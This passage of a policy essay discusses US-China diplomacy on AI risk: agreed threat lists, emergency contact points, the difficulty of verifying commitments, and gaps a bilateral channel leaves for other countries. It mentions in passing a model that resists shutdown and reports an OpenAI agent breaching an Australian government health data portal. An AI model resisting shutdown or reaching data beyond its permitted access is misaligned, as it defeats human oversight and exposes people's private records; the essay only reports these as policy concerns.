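Diplomats can do some things without an agreed list. Biden and Xi had none when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and the exchange of best practices that MacCarthy and Schonander propose could begin with whatever each side's testers already do. Xiao would start the emergency arrangements by naming contact points in the relevant agencies. This step doesn't require a list either, although the contacts would soon have to decide which events justified a call.

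A list also cannot show whether a government is keeping its promises. If China sent no warnings for a year, the United States would not know whether China had had no serious incidents, had failed to notice them or had hidden them. Commitments to keep weapons under human control are just as hard to check. Sheena Greitens, a political scientist interviewed for the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, asks how meaningful such commitments are when outsiders can hardly verify any use of AI in nuclear command. Sullivan says that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that counting algorithms, or working out everything one of them can do, is much harder.

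This is one reason James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same Brookings audience in October that arms control is the wrong framework for AI at present. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. An agreed list would help with the differing views of risk, but officials would have to get the data from tests, company reports and, eventually, some form of inspection.

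A list short enough for the United States and China to agree on may leave out what concerns other countries most. Zhou Bo emphasises the development needs of poorer countries, including access to open models, infrastructure and training. For these countries, depending on foreign companies or lacking useful AI may be a more immediate problem than a model that resists shutdown. Neither problem is likely to appear on a list of threats that the two strongest AI powers share.

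A bilateral channel could also miss incidents in other countries. After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. A strictly bilateral arrangement might require the United States to decide whether to tell China about such a breach, but it would not require the United States to tell Australia.
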